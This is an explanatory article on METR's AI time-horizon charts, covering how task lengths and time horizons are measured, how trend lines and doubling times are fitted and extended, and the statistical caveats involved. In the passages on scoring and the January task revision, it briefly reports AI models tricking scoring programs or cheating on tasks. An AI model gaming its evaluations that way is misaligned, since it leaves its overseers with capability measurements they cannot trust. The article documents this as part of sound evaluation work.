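# Trend lines on AI capability charts: how they are drawn, extended and checked

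## What a trend line on an AI capability chart shows

An AI capability chart plots AI models' performance on a test against their release dates. Analysts draw lines through the points to describe how fast the models have improved, and they often extend a line past the newest point to estimate when models will reach a level none has reached yet. Technology forecasters used this method long before AI. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling at a steady pace and predicted that the doubling would continue. It continued for more than fifty years, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

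The best-known chart of this kind for AI comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) published the original version in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Each point is one frontier model, a model that was among the most capable when it came out. The horizontal axis shows the date on which the model's developer first announced it. The vertical axis shows the model's time horizon, a length of task, from seconds at the bottom to hours at the top. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a time horizon of about 2 seconds, and its o3, from 2025, has one of about 110 minutes.

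The straight line through the points is calculated only from the dates and the time horizons. Its slope corresponds to the time horizon doubling every 207 days, or roughly seven months. The calculation does not use spending on chips, model size or training methods, so the line summarises how time horizons have changed without explaining why.

### What a time horizon is

A model's time horizon is the task length at which analysts predict it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR times skilled people on a fixed set of tasks (the task suite), runs models on the same tasks, and uses each model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon has a roughly even chance of completing a task from the suite that takes a skilled person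 two hours. Most tasks in the suite are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

The hours on the chart are human working time, used to measure how hard a task is. Many people misread them as the length of time an AI can work unattended. If a skilled programmer needs two hours to repair a fault in a program, a model that repairs it in ten minutes has done a two-hour task. Likewise, a job that a person would finish in twenty minutes is a twenty-minute task even if a model runs all night on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the current chart, addresses this misreading and adds that AI agents (models equipped with tools to carry out a task step by step) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A METR note on the chart's limitations (2026), written by one of the chart's main authors, describes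 the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

A time horizon is easy to misread as the time an AI spends working, since the axis is in units of time and the chart is about machines that work on their own. Even careful wording can invite this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes time-horizon metrics as "tracking the duration of tasks AI agents can complete autonomously". That is correct only if "duration" means the time a human would need.

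### Why steady growth makes a straight line

On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal amounts. METR's data don't fit well on such an axis. On a chart twenty centimetres tall with 110 minutes at the top, every time horizon below one minute would fall within the bottom two millimetres, so the early years would look like a flat line.

On a log scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples. The step from 1 minute to 2 minutes is as tall as the step from 1 hour to 2 hours, or from 8 hours to 16. A quantity that grows by the same percentage in every period of equal length therefore rises the same distance each period, and its points lie on a straight line. On an ordinary axis, the same numbers make a curve that stays nearly flat for years and then rises steeply. The bend in that curve does not mark an event, because the percentage growth rate was the same throughout.

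Real data do not have to fall on a straight line. Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder and chief executive, told the New York Times that the organisation had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line". The straight line is a finding about how these models performed on these tasks.

Equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal multiples of human time, but not necessarily equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the time horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks with a method that lets difficulty for the models rise unevenly with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model's time horizon therefore rises from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on the chart. News reports often miss this distinction.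 Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes AI as "getting twice as good" about every seven months, but only the length of the task doubles. METR's own note on limitations warns that a doubled time horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over, partly because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and need more human labour to fix.

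### Doubling times and yearly multiples

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double if it grows by a constant percentage. With a starting value h₀ and a doubling time T, the value after a time t is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

The exponent t/T counts the doublings. If a time horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every 7 months, then after 21 months it has doubled three times and stands at 8 hours. Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides gives

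log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/T

which is the equation of a straight line whose slope is 1/T. A shorter doubling time is a steeper line. A change in h₀ moves the line up or down without tilting it.

A doubling time of T months gives a yearly multiple of 2^(12/T). The three most quoted doubling times for METR's chart are seven months (Kwa and colleagues), about four months for models released since 2023 (METR's January 2026 update), and 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The last column below shows how long a time horizon takes to grow at each rate from one hour to 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues count as a month of human work.

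| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Yearly multiple | From 1 hour to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | about 3.3 | 4.3 years |
| 4 months | 3 | 8 | 2.5 years |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | about 10 | 2.2 years |

Because T is in the exponent, rounding it can noticeably change the yearly multiple. METR's "four months" is 130.8 days, or about 4.3 months, which gives a yearly multiple of 6.9 rather than 8. Small differences in T also compound, so over two years a four-month doubling time multiplies the time horizon by 64 and a 3.6-month one by about 100.

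The same formula can be used to calculate the doubling time between two models. The increase from GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes is a factor of 3,300, or about 11.7 doublings, over the roughly 74 months between their releases. That is one doubling every 6.3 months, a little faster than the line on the chart, which doubles every 6.8. The two figures differ because o3 lies above the line, and the last point affects a calculation from two points far more than a calculation from all of them.

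### Fitted lines, guides and forecasts

A reference line is any line an analyst draws on a chart to compare the data with. Two kinds look the same. The analyst calculates the slope and height of a fitted trend line from the plotted points, so the line moves if a point moves. A doubling-time guide shows a rate the analyst has chosen, such as one doubling every four months, and doesn't change with the points. It lets readers see whether the data are rising faster or slower than that rate.

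Extending a line of either kind gives a projection, the value or date the line reaches if it continues unchanged. A forecast is what somebody expects to happen, allowing for the chance that the line does not continue. A forecaster may adopt a projection as a forecast, but that is a further judgement, which the forecaster is responsible for.

An invented example shows how all of these can come from one set of points. Four models come out six months apart, with time horizons of 10, 15, 30 and 80 minutes. One analyst fits a line to all four points and gets a doubling time of six months. Another draws a guide line with a four-month doubling time through the newest point. A third makes a forecast for a year after the newest model.

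| Month | Measured | Fitted line | Four-month guide | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 min | 9 min | 4 min | |
| 6 | 15 min | 17 min | 10 min | |
| 12 | 30 min | 35 min | 28 min | |
| 18 | 80 min | 69 min | 80 min | |
| 30 | | 4.6 hours | 10.7 hours | 6 hours, with an 80% chance of 2 to 16 |

The fitted line passes fairly near all of the points but touches none of them. The guide misses the early points badly but runs almost exactly through the last two, so a reader who looks only at the right-hand side of the chart would think it fits better. By month 30 the two lines differ by more than a factor of two, and the forecast lies between them. The forecaster thinks the recent speed-up is partly real but also allows for a stall, so the forecast's range starts below the fitted line. If all three were drawn on one chart as dashed lines extending to the right, a reader would need the labels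 to know which was which.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast of AI time horizons at the end of 2026. In mid-January, the leading model had a time horizon of about 5 hours. Extending the long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year gave a projection of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, suspected that progress had sped up and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with one-in-five chances each of less than about 15 hours and more than about 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated a newer model's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra's guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. The new estimate raised the forecast more than fourfold, though adding it would hardly change the slope of a line fitted to every frontier model since 2019.

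The choice of lines can also affect how readers see the existing points. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw one of METR's charts of capability scores, first with no lines, then with only public models, and then with dprkay's own lines. A sudden jump at one family of models, followed by a steeper slope, also fit the points quite well.

METR usually states its projections conditionally. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* projects that AI systems will be able to carry out month-long projects on their own if the trend of the previous six years continues to the end of the decade. Other people tend to leave out the condition when they repeat the claim.

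### Who draws these lines, and what rests on them

Like METR, the research organisation Epoch AI tracks AI progress. It fits lines to several capability measures and tests whether their slopes have changed. OpenAI and Google have published task horizons for work inside their own companies, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses those figures to argue that extensions of METR's line far exceed the horizons seen in real use. Forecasters also use measured rates of progress. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire staff of AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Journalists use the charts too, including those at Transformer, which acknowledges in its critical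 article *Against the METR graph* that it regularly cites the graph.

These lines have some connection to large decisions, though how much is hard to establish. According to the New York Times article, companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips hoping to keep METR's curve rising, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. The article gives no way to separate the chart's influence from that of the models' sales, and its remark that the chart may be holding up the world's stock markets is best read as a half-serious joke.

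The link to safety and government planning is more definite. Kwa and colleagues note that many developers of frontier models have committed to using capability measurements to decide which precautions a model needs. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as one input among several and to fix in advance the observations that would make them revise their plans. One of their examples is an AI system completing a software project of several weeks by itself. That condition is met only when a system has completed such a project, even if a trend line crossed the threshold earlier. Waiting for the measurement can leave little time to prepare, because at a doubling time of 3.6 months, frontier models at half the threshold would reach it in only 3.6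 months.

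## Turning test results into the points on the chart

Every point on METR's chart is an estimate of a time horizon, which nobody can measure directly. Errors can enter at each step of the procedure. Some of them greatly affect a single point but barely change the slope of the line.

### Timing people and running models

Kwa and colleagues drew their original 170 tasks from three collections. One consists of 66 very short tasks that each isolate a single step of a programmer's work, such as picking the shell script out of four files, which takes about three seconds. Most of the other tasks come from HCAST and take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, supplied seven tasks rated at eight hours each. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 timed attempts,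 totaling 2,529 hours.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. A single slow attempt raises this less than it would raise the ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR leaves out failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Where METR has no usable human time, a researcher or outside expert estimates one, as happened for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR adopted in January 2026.

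METR then gives the AI model a set of software tools and has it attempt every task six times, down from about eight in the original paper. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

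METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls with task length along an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. For each model, a computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also gives similar tasks less weight, dividing each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family.

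This example compares two cases in which an invented model attempts 20 invented tasks, five at each of four lengths, with eight runs per task. In the second case, the model also passes all eight runs of one 16-hour task that it always failed in the first.

| Task length | Success, first case | Fitted curve | Success, second case | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
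| 1 hour | 70% | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 37% | 40% | 47% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 12% | 30% | 25% |

The best fit in the first case has h = 140 minutes and β = 1.02, using natural logarithms. For a one-hour task the formula gives 1.02 × (ln 140 − ln 60) = 0.86, and σ(0.86) is about 70%. The point on the chart goes at 2 hours 20 minutes, although none of the tasks was that long.

In the second case the time horizon rises to about 3 hours 27 minutes. The result on one task out of 20 raises it by almost half, even though the model did no better on any task shorter than 16 hours. The 80% time horizon, calculated from the same curve as h × (1/4)^(1/β), falls from 36 minutes to 30 because the new curve is flatter. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, warns of this effect in METR's note on the chart's limitations. This happens because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't fit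 easy and hard tasks independently.

The reverse can also happen. In a METR research note of March 2026, Alexander Barry took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. The altered results are strictly better, yet the model's time horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the curve flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% success at a longer task length.

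A model can consistently pass some tasks near its 50% time horizon and consistently fail others. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen, 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data are all passes or all failures. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent, as the logistic fit assumes. Running the same task again therefore adds little information, and a more precise estimate requires more tasks.

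### Error bars and saturation

METR estimates the uncertainty of each point by bootstrapping. It builds a new task suite by drawing at random from the task families, then from the tasks within them, then from the runs, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the curve again to get a new time horizon. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these time horizons is the confidence interval.

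METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about eleven times the bottom. Kwa wrote in METR's note that the true figure could just as well be 3.5 hours as 6.5. For earlier models, the interval typically ran from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate.

The intervals have widened because the suite is close to saturation. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model mostly passes and tasks that it mostly fails. When a model passes nearly everything, few failures remain to limit how far right the curve can go. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, contrasts this with MMLU, an older multiple-choice test on which models' scores bunched together between 88% and 93% at saturation. On METR's suite, whose longest tasks take people about 30 hours,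 the upper limit of the interval rises sharply instead. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved that model's estimate to 8 hours or to 20.

In May 2026 METR put a notice on its chart page saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on a harder suite. Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to find the time.

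METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows the effect of adding long tasks. It enlarged the suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 rose only slightly, to 5 hours 20 minutes, but its interval shrank to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours. The narrower interval is a real improvement, but it leaves out uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. METR had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, and the bootstrap treats every task length as exact.

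It also leaves out the choice of curve. Barry tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length for Opus 4.6, and the reasonable ones lowered its 50% time horizon by up to 35% and as much as doubled its 80% time horizon. Most results still fell inside the published interval. Barry considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, which seems right because a single task in this suite can affect the result so much.

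### A few tasks at the frontier

In December 2025, LessWrong user shash42 complained in *How to game the METR plot* that people were drawing very large conclusions from very few tasks. That year, the leading models' time horizons had moved through the range from one to four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, but METR put the model's time horizon at 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours.

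The post also raised the possibility of gaming. HCAST's task descriptions are public, and many of the tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A company could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally, since companies want those skills anyway.

METR largely conceded the point about the number of tasks. Kwa wrote in METR's note that the size of the suite had been fine at first but was becoming a problem, because it lacked tasks of more than two hours. Kwa argued that the paper aimed to estimate a slope across several orders of magnitude, and that the exact time horizon of any one model mattered much less. This is a good defence of the long-run line, but it doesn't justify concluding that progress has sped up when a new model lands above the line.

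Opus 4.6's results later gave clear support to the complaint about small numbers. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when Barry removed them, the model's time horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' figures changed by only 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the difference came from the handful of RE-Bench problems, several of which Opus 4.5 had failed on most runs and Opus 4.6 passed on all or nearly all. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate because the model is strong on optimisation problems generally. If so, the drop is not evidence of gaming.

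shash42 had a further suspicion, that the logistic curve itself produces the straight line on the chart. A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic with a cruder curve and still got exponential growth. Another commenter dropped the assumption of a fixed curve shape altogether and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. The METR employee's explanation was that the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of human time, while models' raw scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate. The exponential therefore depends on using human time as the scale, whichever curve METR fits.

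### Errors that move every point together

Individual points are uncertain by a factor of two or more, but Kwa and colleagues gave their seven-month doubling time a margin of only about 19%. The margin is smaller partly because the points range from seconds to hours, and partly because their errors are correlated. Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in how hard they are for AI, so if METR happened to pick easy ones, it would overestimate every model's time horizon.

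If every published time horizon is c times what it should be, every point on a log scale is too high by the same distance. The doubling time stays the same, but the line crosses any given level log₂ c doubling times too early. With a seven-month doubling time, that is seven months too early for a factor of two and about 23 months for a factor of ten.

In practice, models share only some of their errors. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because early points moved down and a late one moved up, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. A change of tasks can therefore change the line's slope, and over a period of two or three years the effect is large enough to matter.

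Errors that grow with task length also change the slope of the trend line. Kwa argues that even these would not affect the long-run doubling time much, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If METR had the lengths of the shortest tasks right and overestimated the longest by a factor of two, with the error growing evenly in between, the true number of doublings would be 12.3, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer than the measured one. The same error would matter more if it built up entirely between 2 hours and 16 hours, a recent stretch of the chart. One of the three doublings there would be false, and the true doubling time for that stretch would be 50% longer than the measured one. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, has raised this worry because most of the longer tasks have estimated human times, not measured ones. A systematic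 mistake in those estimates could make the apparent acceleration of 2025 too large or too small.

### How far the human times can be wrong

People's times vary a lot. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026) did a more extensive check in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published on LessWrong in late November. METR's analysis treats each task's human time as a known number, but ErnestScribbler treated it as uncertain, allowing for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks where METR had used an estimate because nobody succeeded. The reanalysis carried that uncertainty through to the time horizons and then the doubling times.

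The time horizons were sensitive to how human times were handled. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%. People differ in speed, and if METR's testers as a group were off by as much as individuals typically differ, every time horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting the failed attempts raised time horizons by 28 to 47%. When someone gives up after six hours, we know the task takes them longer than six hours, but METR's method discards that information. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

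Barry describes an error in the opposite direction. Some of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably look long only because the tester was slow or someone overestimated the time, and this inflates the time horizons of the best models. Correcting for it might lower them by around 30%, though Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The two corrections are of similar size and would roughly cancel, so neither is a good reason to think the published figures are too high or too low overall.

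METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without knowing who attempted which tasks, and has asked METR for the data. Stronger people finish sooner, so the bias would make the recorded lengths of hard tasks too short compared with those of easy tasks, and the time horizons of the newest models too low compared with those of older ones. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the measured one.

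### Equal distances and equal progress

METR's formula also assumes that difficulty for AI models rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption by replacing log t with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that could be steep at some lengths and flat at others but could never fall. A second version also gave every task its own difficulty, since some tasks are harder or easier than expected for their length. To compare both versions with the ordinary logistic method, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both versions did better than the logistic method on all 12 accuracy measures, although for most individual models the gain was too small to be sure of.

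The flat stretch they found between about 2 and 30 minutes mostly affects models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 generation. Some of their estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals, while those for the strongest models barely change. Compared with other jumps on the chart, the step from a 4-minute to a 15-minute time horizon brought only a small improvement in the chance of success at any task length.

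Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. Once stretched and shifted to fit METR's scale, these ability scores matched METR's published points almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved time horizons did. METR's points may therefore be more reliable for comparing models' abilities than for measuring their time horizons in hours. For tasks longer than 30 hours, Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in step with the logarithm of human time.

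### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If ability can be estimated without human time, a chart can leave human time out altogether. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), does this. It uses item response theory, the branch of statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time, from all of the scores together. In outline, the expected score is

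score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability.

In an invented example, a is 1, an easy benchmark has D = 0 and a hard one has D = 2. A model with C = 1 scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A newer model scores 73% on the hard one, which puts it at C = 3. Both models can be placed on one scale without running the newer model on the easy benchmark, because the older model's two scores connect the benchmarks. An index of this kind can therefore continue after a benchmark saturates by adding newer benchmarks, as long as some models have scores on both the old and the new.

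But the units are arbitrary. Only the difference C − D enters the formula, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. It does move the two models from 1 and 3 to 101 and 103, which turns a tripling of capability into a 2% increase. Multiplying every C and D by ten and dividing a by ten also leaves the predictions unchanged. One commenter on shash42's post compared this to chess ratings, where a player with twice the rating is not twice as good.

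A doubling time requires a true zero, and the index has none. A straight line on an ECI chart still shows that capability has risen by equal amounts in equal times, however anyone shifts or stretches the scale. Analysts can give its slope in points per year and check whether it has become steeper. To get a doubling time, they have to convert points into a quantity that has a true zero, such as hours of human work. If two points on the invented scale corresponded to a fourfold increase in time horizon, a steady gain of two points a year would mean a doubling every six months. If they corresponded to a twofold increase, the same line would mean a doubling every year. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch suggests that the conversion may not be constant along the scale, in which case one straight line would correspond to different doubling times at different heights.

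## Fitting the line and measuring its doubling time

To get a doubling time from a set of time horizons, an analyst chooses the models and the period, takes the base-2 logarithm of each horizon, and fits a straight line to those logarithms against release date. The slope is the number of doublings per day, so 1 divided by the slope is the doubling time in days. The choice of models and period affects the result far more than the fitting does, and METR's published doubling times range from 89 to 207 days depending on that choice.

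### The calculation, with three models

METR uses ordinary least squares, which finds the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. If xᵢ is a model's release date, yᵢ is the base-2 logarithm of its time horizon, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models, then the slope b and the doubling time T are

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², T = 1/b

With natural logarithms the line is the same, but T is ln 2 divided by the slope.

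The example below uses three well-known models, GPT-2, GPT-4 and o3. The horizons for GPT-4 and o3 come from Time Horizon 1.1, METR's January 2026 data release. METR did not run GPT-2 on the new tasks, so the example uses GPT-2's original horizon, as METR did for its own line.

| Model | Release date | Days after GPT-2 | Time horizon | log₂ of the horizon in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 0 | 2 seconds | 1.0 |
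| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,489 | 3.5 minutes | 7.7 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2,253 | 121 minutes | 12.8 |

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon doubled 6.7 times in 1,489 days, or once every 222 days (7.3 months). From GPT-4 to o3, it doubled 5.1 times in 764 days, or once every 149 days (4.9 months). Over the whole period, it doubled once every 191 days (6.3 months). GPT-2's horizon is rounded to 2 seconds, so the doubling time from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could be anywhere from 6.9 to 7.7 months. A least-squares line through all three points has a doubling time of 194 days, close to the 196.5 days METR gets from its full set of frontier models.

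The horizons used to calculate a doubling time have to come from the same release. On the original tasks, METR's January table lists horizons of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 94 minutes for o3. With those figures, the doubling time is 203 days for the first pair and 185 for the second, so most of the apparent speed-up disappears even though the models and dates are the same. Combining GPT-4's horizon from one release with o3's from the other would give a third result. According to its chart page, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, so later horizons differ again from the January ones.

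### Which models to include

METR fits its line only to frontier models, which were 17 of the 33 models it had measured on the original suite and 11 of 14 in Time Horizon 1.1. The line therefore describes the best that anyone could use at each date. Adding weaker models lowers the line, and also changes its slope if they come mostly from one end of the period. For example, adding a batch of small, cheap models from the latest year would make progress look slower even if the best models were improving as fast as before.

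The effect of including models that did not set records depends on how weak they are. The January table lists ten models from 2025 with horizons on the original suite. Seven of them had the longest horizon on the list when they came out, and a line fitted to those seven has a doubling time of 147 days. Adding the other three, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, changes it to 150 days, but all three were close to the frontier. METR also measured Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen that year, and models further behind the frontier could move the line more.

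The frontier on the chart also has gaps. METR tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent releases without a time horizon. If METR does not measure the first model to reach some level, the chart shows that level being reached later than it was.

Some analysts restrict the line to one company or one size of model, so that a cheap mid-sized release doesn't look like a stall. dprkay redrew METR's capability chart in several ways, including one version with only Anthropic's Opus models and another with only the largest model family available at each date. dprkay also proposed a sudden jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A single straight line through all the models would hide both the jump and the change in slope.

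### Which date to use

Kwa and colleagues dated each model by its public announcement. For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI no longer offers, they ran replacements that OpenAI advertises as equally good and kept the original models' dates.

Even a public date can be ambiguous. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In the example above, the doubling time from GPT-4 to o3 is 4.9 months using the April date, and would be 4.2 months using the December date.

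Models can also be plotted by the date on which a company first had them working internally, though outsiders usually don't know that date. If every company held its models back for the same length of time, using internal dates would move the whole line to the left without changing its slope. If the delay changes over time, the slope changes too. Suppose two models come out 16 months apart, with horizons of 1 hour and 16 hours. The horizon has doubled four times, or once every four months. If the first model was ready eight months before its release and the second only two, the internal dates are 22 months apart and the doubling time is 5.5 months. Release dates therefore make progress look faster than it was inside the laboratory when companies shorten the delay, and slower when they lengthen it.

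### Where to start

The choice of start year affects the doubling time of METR's trend line more than any other factor METR has published. In Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time is 196.5 days for models released since 2019, 130.8 days for those released since 2023 and 88.6 days for those released since 2024.

Part of the difference comes from the lack of progress between two versions of GPT-4. On the new tasks, the March 2023 version has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version 3.6 minutes. These eight flat months fall within a period that starts in early 2023 but not one that starts in 2024. In the three-model example, replacing the March version with the November one shortens the doubling time between GPT-4 and o3 from 4.9 months to 3.4 and lengthens the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4 from 7.3 months to 8.4.

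Analysts' estimates of the doubling time differ even for the same year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August, compared with 210 days historically. Kwa and colleagues had found 143 days for 2024 models. Each estimate rests on a handful of models, so treating one or two of them differently is enough to explain the gap between 143 and 185 days.

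An analyst who picks the start year after seeing the points can nearly always find a steep slope by starting just after a flat stretch. METR's practice of giving several start years side by side is a reasonable protection against this, but it doesn't show whether the faster recent slope is a lasting change in the trend.

### Which tasks, and which success rate

In the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 others, in some cases because models could cheat on them or because the instructions were confusing. It also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR tested five models on the original tasks with both programs. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, the largest decrease, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, the largest increase. A doubling time calculated from those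 two models alone would drop from 135 days to 106. Random variation between runs probably explains some of these differences, and on the enlarged suite the three models that METR compared had nearly the same horizons with either program. METR attributes only a small share of the January changes in results to the software switch.

METR says progress since 2023 has been about 20% faster on the new suite. The doubling time is 21% shorter, so there are 26% more doublings per year.

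The lengths of the tasks matter as well as their number, because time horizons rise easily through the flat stretch that Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes. The horizon doubled about four times between GPT-4 (March 2023, 3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025, 60 minutes), and three of those doublings lie in the flat range. Part of the fast growth after GPT-4 may therefore come from the scale. The scale doesn't explain the growth in the rest of 2025, because the rise from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 with Claude Opus 4.5 was all above the flat range, and the horizon still doubled every 113 days.

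The success rate makes much less difference to the slope. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days for the 80% time horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon. With the logistic curve, the 80% horizon is 2/β doublings below the 50% horizon, where β is the steepness of the model's curve in natural logarithms. If β is about the same for every model, the two lines are parallel. The 80% horizons in the original data were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, or 2 to 2.6 doublings, so the 80% line reaches any task length about 13 to 17 months after the 50% line. If newer models had flatter curves than older ones, the 80% line would have the longer doubling time.

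METR doesn't publish a line for 99% success. Fitting one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably.

### Why SWE-bench gave half the doubling time

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to published results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from large open-source projects such as Django and matplotlib. From late 2023 through 2024, the time horizon on these tasks doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

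METR suspects that the human time estimates for SWE-bench Verified make its trend line too steep. The estimates are for an engineer who has already spent a few hours learning the program, while METR's own times come from contractors who start without that knowledge. The SWE-bench estimates were lower than the contractors' times, especially on the easiest tasks, which determine the horizons of the weaker, earlier models. If those early horizons are too short and the later ones are about right, the line rises too quickly.

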